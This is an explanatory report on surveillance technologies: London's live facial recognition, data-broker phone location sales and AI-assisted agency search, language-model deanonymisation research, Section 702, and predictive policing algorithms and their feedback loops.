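The Metropolitan Police usually runs its cameras from vans. From October 2025 to March 2026 it tried fixing them to lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street in Croydon, south London. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations. Those arrested included a woman who had been wanted for over 20 years. The system gave one false alert, flagging someone who was not on the watchlist, and officers stopped that person briefly before letting them go.

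At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras scanned for about 100 hours in six months, so they were off about 98% of the time. Under its own rules, the Met switches them on only when officers are there to respond, but the hardware could run all day.

Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier. The Met presents this as evidence that the cameras work, but it gives no figures for similar streets without cameras, so the fall could have other causes.

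In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced that it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year and speed up the rollout across London from 2027. The force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026) says the cameras will move as crime patterns change. *Fixed facial recognition cameras to be installed in West End* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that opposes the plan, says six more areas are due to get them in the coming year. The plan doesn't name Oxford Street, but vans already scan people there. On July 23, vans outside Oxford Circus station scanned about 50,000 faces in six hours, which produced 12 alerts and 4 arrests.

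The Met's policy covers overt use of live facial recognition, so people have some chance of avoiding a deployment, but only if they find out about it before they reach the cameras. They can sometimes see a van in time to take another street. Cameras on lampposts are harder to avoid, particularly for people who work in the area.

The Met is also testing devices that let an officer identify one person on the spot. The public learned of the trial in February 2026, after a Green member of the London Assembly repeatedly questioned the mayor. The London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026) reports that the trial involves around 100 devices over six months. At the time, the Met stated on its website that it did not use the technology.

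### How often the alerts are right

How many alerts are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. An example using the Croydon crowd and invented rates illustrates this.

Suppose 470,000 people pass the cameras and 1 in 5,000, or 94 people, is on the watchlist. If the system catches 90% of them, it finds about 85. If it also gives a false alert for 1 in every 10,000 of the others, that adds about 47 false alerts. Only 85 of the 132 alerts, or about 64%, would be right.

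The police can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but they then miss more people on the list. In the table, the stricter setting gives a tenth as many false alerts but finds only 80% of the people on the list. All the figures are illustrative.

| Setting | People passing | On the list | Found | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 470,000 | 94 | 85 | 47 | 64% |
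| Stricter | 470,000 | 94 | 75 | 5 | 94% |
| Looser | 100 million | 20,000 | 18,000 | 10,000 | 64% |
| Stricter | 100 million | 20,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | 94% |

The last two rows apply the same percentages to a city that scans 100 million faces a day, as London would if each of its nine million people passed about eleven cameras. The looser setting would produce 10,000 false alerts a day. The stricter one would produce 1,000, but it would fail to recognize 2,000 more people on the list.

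The Met's real results are much better than those in the example. In the year to September 2025, 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were right. In 2026, there were 17 confirmed false alerts, about one for every 270,000 faces. The Met counted another 50 or so alerts as true without confirming them, but even if all of those were wrong, almost 98% of alerts would have been right. As recently as 2020, 87.5% of alerts were false, according to deployment records cited by South West Londoner, a local news site.

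At this low error rate, scanning 100 million faces a day would produce about 370 false alerts daily. A longer watchlist would produce more, because each extra entry is another person a passer-by might resemble.

The Met's accuracy also depends on where it uses the technology. About 1 in 1,600 of the faces scanned in 2026 set off an alert, and the Met mostly picks places with a lot of crime. By contrast, Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that British Transport Police, which covers the railways, spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces in London, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

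In 2026, about half of the Met's live facial recognition alerts led to an arrest and a tenth to some other outcome. The Met recorded no action after more than a third of alerts. Since nearly all the alerts were correct, most of the people in those cases were on the watchlist. Deployment records can't show how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed.

Some people are on the police watchlist so that officers can check they are complying with court conditions. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Many people would support such checks, but the other 27 were complying and still had to account for themselves. While they remain on the list, another camera could lead to another stop. Scanning is brief and mostly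 without consequence for the average Londoner, but much harder to escape for the roughly 18,000 people on the list.

### Who the errors fall on

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published a test of the Met's software in 2023. Volunteers walked past the cameras among ordinary crowds. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognized 89% of them, and with a watchlist of 10,000 it gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no significant differences by ethnicity or sex at that threshold. At lower thresholds, Black people were significantly more likely to set off false alerts. At 0.64, the threshold the Met currently uses, the test produced no false alerts.

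The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition algorithms from around the world. In 2019 it found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some ethnic groups than for others, although the most accurate had much smaller gaps. The best algorithms can now find the right person among 12 million mugshots more than 99% of the time. Mugshots are well lit and face the camera, so these results are a weaker guide to accuracy on a crowded pavement.

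The Met's live facial recognition system gave false alerts on ten people in the year to September 2025, eight of them Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met considers the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten is a small number, and the Met uses its cameras more often in areas with large Black populations. Among the London Assembly's examples, Thornton Heath in Croydon has the highest share of Black residents, at 40%. But even if 40% of everyone scanned that year had been Black, at least eight of the ten would be Black by chance only about one time in 80.

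That doesn't prove that the software is biased. If Black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, Black passers-by will resemble more of the entries, so the software will produce more false alerts for them even if it treats every pair of faces equally. To fix that, the Met would have to change who goes on the list rather than the algorithm.

The consequences of these ten errors were milder than those in the plate reader cases. Officers did not stop four of the people, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert.

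### Covering the face and recognition without one

Covering the face makes recognition harder but doesn't reliably prevent it. In 2020 NIST drew masks onto photographs to test whether algorithms could still match two pictures of the same person. The best algorithms' failure rate rose from about 0.3% without masks to about 5% with them, and many others failed 20% to 50% of the time. Algorithms submitted later that year did better. Matching two good photographs is easier than picking a stranger out of a crowd, so a mask worn with a hat and sunglasses probably gives more protection in the street than masks did in this test.

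Covering your face can attract the police. During a 2019 trial of the cameras in Romford, a man covered his face as he walked past. Officers stopped him and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behavior.

Software can also recognize people by other features, such as their gait. In *OpenGait*, Fan and colleagues (2023) tested a model that identified nearly everyone in laboratory footage of people walking normally, but only about three quarters when they wore coats. It identified roughly two thirds of people in footage from a supermarket. Researchers have since improved on these results, but gait recognition still needs an earlier recording of the person walking, and police have far fewer of those than photographs.

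In 2025 Julian Todt, Felix Morsbach and Thorsten Strufe of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology identified people from Wi-Fi signals, without a camera. Wi-Fi devices regularly report to the router how its signal reaches them, so that the router can aim the signal better. A person's body changes these reports. The reports are unencrypted, so anyone in range can record them. The researchers had 197 people walk through a laboratory and trained a model on the recordings. The model then identified them with close to 100% accuracy, and they did not need to carry a phone.

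Doing this in a café would be harder. The model can recognize only people whose recordings it was trained on, in a setting like the one where those recordings were made, and in a café the furniture would move and several people would be present at once. An operator could still use it to notice that the same unnamed person had come back, and perhaps identify them later.

Strangers with consumer devices can identify people too. In 2024, two Harvard students streamed video from Meta's camera glasses to a program that ran faces through PimEyes, a face search engine, and then looked up names and home addresses. Meta did not supply this function; the students combined products already on sale. The strangers they identified had no sign to warn them and no watchlist policy to complain about.

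### Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo in the High Court

On February 23, 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. The brother was on the watchlist because he was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes even though he had shown them several identity documents.

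Better software might have told the brothers apart, but close relatives are among the hardest cases for any system. Thompson's experience also shows why it is difficult to contest an alert on the spot. The officers had a computer match, and he had to prove that he was someone else.

Thompson sued the Met together with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who says the cameras have led her to avoid protests and public events. On April 21, 2026, the High Court dismissed their case.

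The two sides agreed that live facial recognition interferes with the rights to private life, free expression and assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights. They disagreed on whether the Met's policy set clear enough limits to make the interference lawful. In 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police because its rules left officers too much choice about whom to look for and where. Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met's policy, adopted in September 2024, had the same flaw.

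The judges held that it did not. The policy allows the cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, at protective security operations such as major events, or where police have specific intelligence that a wanted person will be present. It limits who can go on a watchlist, and a senior officer has to authorize each deployment after considering whether it is proportionate. The claimants objected that the Met can choose hotspots partly on "operational experience." The judges took this to mean the evidence-based knowledge of the force as a whole, rather than one officer's hunch.

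*The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) explains how the Met defines a hotspot. The Met lays a grid of hexagons over London, scores each one on three years of crime data, and counts the top 25% in each local command's territory as hotspots. This rule is clear but relative, so a quarter of the hexagons in a quiet part of London qualify even if they have little crime compared with the rest of the city. When the Met scanned about 12,000 people outside Richmond station in March 2026, it got three alerts and made no arrests. A second visit in October produced two alerts and no arrests.

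Page, who teaches law at the University of Birmingham, stresses that the claimants left many questions out of the case. They did not argue that the Met's use of the cameras was unnecessary or disproportionate. They raised discrimination but brought no claim under the law that requires public bodies to consider equality. The court also declined to say how the policy would apply to permanent cameras, calling the question speculation. Two months later, the Met announced fixed cameras for the West End. Thompson plans to appeal.

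The case shows the limits of contesting a whole system in court. Bridges won in 2020, and police forces learned from the ruling how to write policies that judges would accept. Londoners can now check each deployment against published rules, but the Met scans far more people than it did in 2020.

### Regulators, Parliament and the European rule

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has audited five other police forces' use of facial recognition. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the forces accepted all 107 of its recommendations, at least in part. An audit can make a force keep better records and train its staff, but it doesn't give passers-by a way to decline a scan.

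In May 2026 the government confirmed that its Police Reform Bill would create a legal framework for police facial recognition and an independent regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). In January it had announced £26 million for a national facial recognition system and £11.6 million for live facial recognition, so it evidently plans to regulate the technology while expanding it.

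Londoners' opinions are mixed. The Met cites support of around 80%, while a survey by Face Int, a company that sells facial recognition, found that 66% of Londoners saw the technology as a step toward a surveillance society. Many people probably hold both views. In the United States, opponents of plate readers could ask a city council to cancel a contract. The Met runs its own cameras across the capital, so opponents there have to persuade the force, the mayor or Parliament. A force can change its mind. Computer Weekly reports that Essex Police, just outside London, halted its deployments until it had reduced the risks of bias and inaccuracy.

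The European Union has a stricter rule, which does not bind Britain. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law allowing such use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

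A list of 18,000 people would be hard to justify under that rule. The Met credits its cameras with catching "prolific shoplifters," and shoplifting is not one of the listed crimes. But the exceptions would still let a European government install the cameras and turn them on for serious cases. Searching stored footage is subject to looser conditions, so a person who isn't scanned live in a European city may still be identified later from an ordinary recording.

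## Phone location data sold by brokers and read by language models

A camera in Norfolk or Croydon records only the people who pass it, but a phone goes wherever its owner goes, including indoors. Apps and advertising produce location records all day as a side effect, and companies called data brokers buy and resell them. American agencies are among the customers, and they maintain that the warrant rule from *Carpenter* doesn't apply to purchases.

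### From a weather app to an immigration officer

Suppose a woman opens a free weather app at 8:05 a.m. She has let it use her location to show the local forecast. Her location can now leave the phone in two ways, according to *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

Many apps contain tracking code written by another company. Developers include it to add features, study their users or earn money, and it can send the phone's location to the company that wrote it, which may sell the data. Location data can also leave the phone through advertising auctions. When an app has space for an ad, it offers the space to dozens or hundreds of marketing firms, which bid in less than a second. All of these firms, including the losing bidders, receive data about the user to help them decide. These auctions send out the average European's data a few hundred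 times a day.

Either way, the record contains the time, the location, the app, some details about the phone, and usually an advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognize the same phone in different apps. Brokers collect the records and sell them to companies that make search tools for governments.

One such tool now used in the United States is Webloc, sold by Penlink of Lincoln, Nebraska. Documents that Citizen Lab obtained describe constantly updated records from up to 500 million devices, which customers can search up to three years back. Customers have included Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US military, the Texas state police, and police departments in Los Angeles, Dallas and Baltimore. Penlink replied that the researchers had described products that no longer exist, but did not name them. Webloc can't be one of them, since ICE was still paying for it in October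 2026.

Other agencies buy similar data. An internal document published in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) shows that Customs and Border Protection tracked phones with data from the advertising industry. This data often comes from video games, dating services and fitness trackers. The FBI told the Senate in March that it still buys location data (Techdirt, *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data*, 2026).

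The industry admits that much of this data is wrong. Citizen Lab argues that the errors hardly matter to an agency following one person, as long as that person's phone is somewhere in the data. They matter more when an agency starts with a place and asks who was there, because a wrong location could put someone at a protest they never attended.

### Four points are enough

Brokers have long defended selling phone location data by saying that advertising IDs are anonymous. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, has said that the IDs "offer no anonymity in the marketplace," because many businesses link them to names, addresses and phone numbers. Even if every name and link were deleted, a person's movements would still identify them.

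In the classic study *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) examined fifteen months of phone company records for 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location hourly, and only as precisely as the nearest antenna allowed. For 95% of people, four points picked at random from their record matched no one else in the dataset.

To name the person behind a unique location record, someone still has to know four of the places that person has been, and when. This is often easy, because employers, relatives and social media followers know far more.

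An invented example shows how an analyst can identify someone in location data that contains no names. A dental nurse lives with her husband and teenage son in a city with a million phones. Three phones are at her house overnight, and only one of them is at the dental practice on weekdays. Her home and workplace are enough to identify her phone, and the analyst can then read the rest of its record, including 90 minutes at a cancer clinic on a Tuesday morning.

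An analyst can also start with the clinic, trace each phone recorded there to the house where it stays overnight, and look up who lives in that house.

Even if a broker blurred locations before selling them, a few routines could still single out one phone. Suppose each location covers a whole neighborhood, 2,000 other phones are in the nurse's neighborhood overnight, and 0.5% of the city's phones spend the workday in the same district as hers. If home and workplace were unrelated, about ten other phones would match both. She also has choir practice on Thursday evenings, in an area where 1% of phones spend that time. Including it reduces the expected number of other matches to 0.1, so there is roughly a 90% chance that hers is the only match.

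De Montjoye and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Uniqueness fell only as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so by their formula, data ten times coarser would still single out about four fifths as many people. But if the clinic shares its neighborhood with a supermarket and a school, blurring the locations prevents the analyst from telling which of them the nurse visited.

### What language models add

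An analyst with a database could find the nurse in an afternoon without a language model. Language models reduce the skill and time needed to search many databases together, and they can read text, which location tools can't.

*Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026) reports that ICE announced in October that it intended to give Penlink a contract for a single platform holding billions of communication records. The platform would combine live wiretaps, call records, email, financial records, social media data and lists of every phone that connected to a particular cell tower. Agents would question an AI assistant in plain English, and it would summarize, map and chart the answers. It would also transcribe and translate recordings. Penlink already sells ICE a program called PLX for analyzing records that phone and technology companies hand over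 under court orders.

ICE wants the system to log every use of the assistant. Those logs could help an auditor find misuse if officials read them, which Norfolk's officials long failed to do with theirs. ICE did not say whether the new platform would use Webloc's purchased data. It is also seeking 142 contract intelligence analysts under a program expected to cost more than $100 million, so it evidently doesn't expect software to replace people yet.

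Schneier thought the ability to read messages in bulk would extend spying to everyone. The Department of Homeland Security lists an ICE project, not yet deployed as of October, that would use a language model to search and summarize translated wiretap recordings.

### Linking anonymous accounts to real people

People who post under a false name have relied on the effort it takes to identify them. In a test by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent identified two thirds of a group of Hacker News users, which suggests that this effort is disappearing. They also ran larger experiments to test how well the method works when there are many possible matches.

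Recall is the share of findable people whom the software correctly identifies. Precision is the share of its guesses that are right. Software that guesses only when a match is very likely will have high precision and lower recall.

The software first used a language model to summarize what each account revealed about its owner, such as job, city and interests. It then converted each summary into a list of numbers, much as face recognition does with faces, and used these to draw up a shortlist. Another model picked the most likely candidate from the shortlist, and the system guessed only when its confidence was high enough. The table gives recall at a setting where 99% of guesses were right, alongside results for an older method that relies on structured data such as film ratings.

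| Task | Accounts to match | Candidates | Recall with language models | Recall with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| Match users across Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's older and newer comments | 5,000 | 10,000 | about a third | almost none |

When the researchers accepted 90% precision instead of 99%, recall on the LinkedIn task rose to about 55%. The film forum results were poor mainly because the software had only people's opinions on films to work with, and about half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, it identified 3% of those users and 48% of the users who had mentioned ten or more films in both places. People who post a lot are therefore much easier to identify.

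These figures can't be applied to the whole population. The Hacker News users, like those in the smaller test, had linked their own profiles. In the Reddit tests, the software matched two halves of one account, which are more alike than a person's public and secret accounts. Many people also post too little for the software to use. The researchers say their recall figures may be too high for real anonymous accounts.

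The task also gets harder with more candidates. On the LinkedIn task, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers project about 45% with a million candidates, but they did not test that many. Newer models have come out since, so recall today is probably higher for any number of candidates.

The biggest uncertainty concerns searches in which very few accounts have a match, such as an agency checking every account on a platform against a list of suspects. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the software would find at least 9% of the matches, and 90% of its guesses would be right. They based this partly on a test of 5,000 accounts that had no match. The software must have made no wrong guesses on those accounts at that setting, because a single one would have pushed the share of right guesses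 far below 90%. But zero errors in 5,000 tries is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%. At that rate, a search of a million accounts would return about 600 wrong names and nine right ones. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would require a much larger test.

An investigator could still use such a list for leads, but the danger to people wrongly named depends on how carefully the investigator checks each one.

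### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Agencies need suppliers for their language models, and in 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, tried to limit how the military could use its models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

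In February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The label allows the department to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. The Pentagon had relied on two legal provisions, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In August, a federal judge in Northern California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She concluded that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. But on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop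 it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out, though Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review.

The government has a serious argument that a military that builds software into its operations needs to know the supplier will not disable part of it in a crisis. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and voters can replace the people who make those decisions, but they did not elect Anthropic's executives. If each supplier could add its own conditions, the department would also have to track different rules for every tool.

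The weakness in this argument is that agencies consider it lawful to buy Americans' location data without a warrant, so "all lawful purposes" covers a great deal. Just Security warns that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans. A company that objects to such use can't rely on existing law to prohibit it. A supplier's refusal is also a poor safeguard for the public, since the Pentagon soon found replacements.

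### Leaving the phone at home and changing the settings

If the nurse leaves her phone at home when she goes to the clinic, the brokers' data will show it at her house on a workday morning. This is the most reliable way to keep one visit secret, but she has to think of it beforehand, because Webloc's customers can search years of past records. She also can't use her phone for directions or take a call from her son's school, and a plate reader may still photograph her car.

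Changing privacy settings is less of a burden. She can deny location access to apps that don't need it, and she can reset the advertising ID or, on an Android phone, delete it. Resetting the ID gives limited protection, because the phone will still be at the same house at night and the same practice on weekdays, which can link the new ID to the old one. Denying location access is more useful, but a broker can still estimate her city from her internet address, and some tracking code works out a position from nearby Wi-Fi networks.

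Californians can also use the state's Delete Act to ask all registered data brokers at once to delete their records. The request does not cover records that brokers have already sold to a government.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app can't read the phone's advertising ID. No law required Apple to do this, and it used privacy to sell iPhones. This is the strongest evidence that competition can give people a way to escape tracking, and it fits the economists' prediction that firms will compete for customers who dislike being tracked.

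Citizen Lab found that the prompt had limited access to location data, and that Google's changes to Android permissions had limited it much less. Refusing takes one tap, so people need no technical skill to benefit.

Data collectors adapted by concentrating on apps that need the phone's location, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps. iPhones treat tracking and location as separate permissions, so a person can refuse tracking and still let the weather app use her location. Without an advertising ID, her records are harder to connect with those from other apps, but a single app that logs her location often enough can reveal her home and workplace.

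The prompt also has no effect on phone companies, which know roughly where every phone is because they have to connect its calls. AT&T and Verizon both sold access to their customers' locations, so switching from one to the other would not have helped. The Federal Communications Commission fined them for this, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in favor of the fines, Techdirt reports.

### State bans and the California veto

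States can restrict what data companies sell more easily than what data federal agencies buy. Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data* reports that Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey and Virginia banned or heavily restricted the sale of certain sensitive data in 2026. Maryland and Oregon had done so earlier.

Oregon's law bans the sale of data that places someone within 1,750 feet, or about a third of a mile. That protects the nurse's clinic visit fairly well but is less effective at keeping her anonymous, because a broker can still sell coarser data that would show her daily pattern.

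A ban in California would have mattered more, because the state has the largest population and many of the companies that handle the data. Its legislature passed one, AB 1542, which covered precise location. Advertising groups urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, according to MediaPost's *Ad Groups Seek Veto Of California Bill Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026), and he vetoed it in September. He called the bill a "categorical ban" that went "a step too far," according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. Consumer Reports, which had supported the bill, called the veto a gift to data brokers and scammers. Legislators can try again next year with a narrower version.

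### Section 702 and the purchases Congress has not stopped

The federal government also collects messages directly. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the calls and emails of foreigners abroad. When one of them writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's side of the conversation too. The FBI can search for and read it without a warrant, and the American will probably never find out, as Techdirt explains.

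Congress let FISA Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026, but collection under it did not stop. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a special court approves the program a year at a time, and agencies may continue until the current approval runs out. The court last approved it in March, so collection can continue until about March 2027. In November, the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law.

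Legislators disagree about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. Defenders of the current practice argue that the agencies already hold the messages lawfully, so searching them requires no new permission. Goitein (2026) argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has allowed the government to evade privacy protections for too long.

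The timing of the vote could determine whether the program is reformed. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that some Democrats want to help the administration extend the program through the annual defense bill, even though the new Democratic majority would probably reform it. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include the extension in the bill.

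A warrant rule for Section 702 would not by itself stop agencies from buying data. A 2024 House bill was meant to stop those purchases, but it stalled. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress asked for an investigation into purchases of Americans' location data by ICE and other agencies.

As with plate searches, people can't challenge a purchase they don't know about. The intelligence agencies published their first report on buying commercial data in September 2026, with some figures on spending and use. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, notes that federal law enforcement has disclosed nothing comparable and wants Congress to require such disclosure. Europeans face the same problem. Citizen Lab sent 96 requests for information to European and British authorities, and 39 British police forces would neither confirm nor deny that they held any information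 about Webloc.

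## Predictive policing in the United States and Britain

Predictive policing uses past records to estimate where crime will happen or who will be involved in it, whereas plate readers, face cameras and phone records show where people are or have been. Police in the United States and Britain have tried both kinds of prediction, but the best-known American tools are no longer in use.

Some predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to map which blocks to patrol. It affects whoever is there, usually by making them more likely to meet an officer. Other software uses a person's history with the police to give them a score, which stays with them wherever they go.

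### How PredPol chose its boxes

PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. It used the type, date, time and location of each recorded crime. The software divided a city into squares of 150 by 150 meters, about the size of a city block, and estimated the crime rate in each.

The estimate borrowed from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while:

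rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the square's background rate, which the software took from the past year's records. The rest of the formula adds a temporary increase after each crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the effect fades.

Suppose a square has a burglary every 100 days on average, so μ is 0.01 a day. Let θ be 0.2 and ω be 0.1. The day after a burglary, the estimated rate is 0.028 a day, almost three times the usual level. After a week it is 0.02, and after a month it is nearly back to normal. Even at its highest, the chance of a burglary in that square on any one day is below 3%.

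Every morning the software recalculated the rates, and commanders printed a map of the 20 squares with the highest rates for each shift. Officers were supposed to "get in the box" when they had time and decide for themselves what to do there.

### The field trials

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, compared predictive policing software with human crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, in southeast England. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol. Each day the software and an analyst separately drew boxes of the same size on a map to predict where crime would occur. The researchers measured accuracy by counting crimes in boxes that officers had not received, so that patrols would not deter the crimes being counted.

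| Area | Crimes inside the software's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The boxes covered 1.3% of Southwest Los Angeles and about 0.1% of each Kent area, so the software did much better than chance, but at least 90% of the crimes happened outside the boxes.

The researchers then tested the effect on crime in three Los Angeles police divisions over 510 days. Each day, officers received either the software's map or the analyst's, chosen at random, and didn't know which they had. With the software's maps, burglary and car crime fell by an average of 7.4% for every 1,000 minutes of patrol time in the boxes. With the analysts' maps, the drop was less than half as large and not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of program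 evaluations, rates the approach "Promising" based on this trial and lists the program as no longer active.

Other experiments were less encouraging. In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tried a different model, which used recent crimes, juvenile arrests, and the number of residents on probation or parole to make predictions for squares 400 feet on each side. The research organization RAND evaluated it and found no statistical evidence that crime fell, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). In Philadelphia, researchers randomly assigned police districts to different kinds of patrol. Property crime fell by about 31% in predicted areas patrolled by a marked car, but the drop was not statistically significant.

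Statistical significance is hard to reach because crime in such small areas is rare. In Southwest Los Angeles, 46 crimes fell inside the software's undisclosed boxes over 117 days. If patrols had cut that to 35, they would have prevented about a quarter of the crimes, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

Researchers running a trial in Pittsburgh reported drops in serious violent crime of 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, which suggests their presence deterred crime. The researchers also found that a simple moving average of past crimes captured more crime than other models, including models like PredPol's.

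### 23,631 predictions in Plainfield

In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology, checked 23,631 predictions the software made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. A police captain told the reporters the department had hardly used the software and had since dropped it.

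The reporters left out every box that an officer had visited, because the company said patrols prevented crime there. If no crime followed a visit, the prediction could have been wrong or the patrol could have worked. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that only Plainfield supplied records of officers' visits over a long enough period, so nobody knows how typical the city was.

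The Markup's result conflicts less with the Los Angeles trial than it seems to, because the trial measured the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes, while The Markup measured the share of boxes that had a crime. In Southwest Los Angeles, the software drew almost 4,700 boxes over those 117 days, so only about one box in 100 had a crime. Forecasting methods have improved since then, but burglary on any one block during any one shift is still rare, so most boxes will be empty. Low base rates also produce false alerts in facial recognition.

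The software's boxes also tended to stay in the same places. In Southwest Los Angeles, 97% reappeared the next day, and 62% were still there 30 days later. People living on those blocks could therefore see extra patrols for weeks, mostly on days when nothing happened, and could avoid the boxes only by moving.

### How patrols create records and records attract patrols

Police records include only the crimes that police know about. If patrols find more crime where they go, and software sends them where the records show the most crime, past patrols can determine where future patrols go.

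In a hypothetical example, two districts have the same amount of crime and share one patrol car. The car has a 10% chance of finding a crime each day, whichever district it patrols. Police files show 60 crimes in the first district and 40 in the second because police used to spend more time in the first. The software therefore sends the car to the first district on 60% of days. After 1,000 days, the car has found about 60 more crimes in the first district and 40 more in the second. The files now show about 120 and 80, which seems to confirm that the first district has more crime. If the department instead always sends the car to the district with the longer file, the files end up more skewed, at about 160 and 40.

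In a 2016 study, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California, and compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health surveys. The algorithm would have repeatedly sent police to the same low-income and minority neighborhoods, although the survey data suggested that drug users were distributed differently.

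*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes mathematically how predictive policing divides patrols between two districts. If the districts have equal crime, the long-run split depends on the starting records and on luck. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the patrol car eventually goes to the second district every day, even though that district has only 52% of the crime.

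With rates that close and no records deleted, the police files would have to grow billions of times over before even 90% of patrols went to the second district. The feedback loop matters more when the districts differ more and old records expire. In the researchers' simulations with Oakland data, where 1% of the records disappeared each round, the busier of two areas received all the patrols within 1,000 days, although its share of the crime would have justified only 57%.

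### Whether victim reports weaken the loop

PredPol had a good reply to these studies. It said it did not use drug offenses, traffic citations or arrests, and the company behind HunchLab, a rival product, said it too relied on crimes reported by victims. Victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their reports should make the records more accurate.

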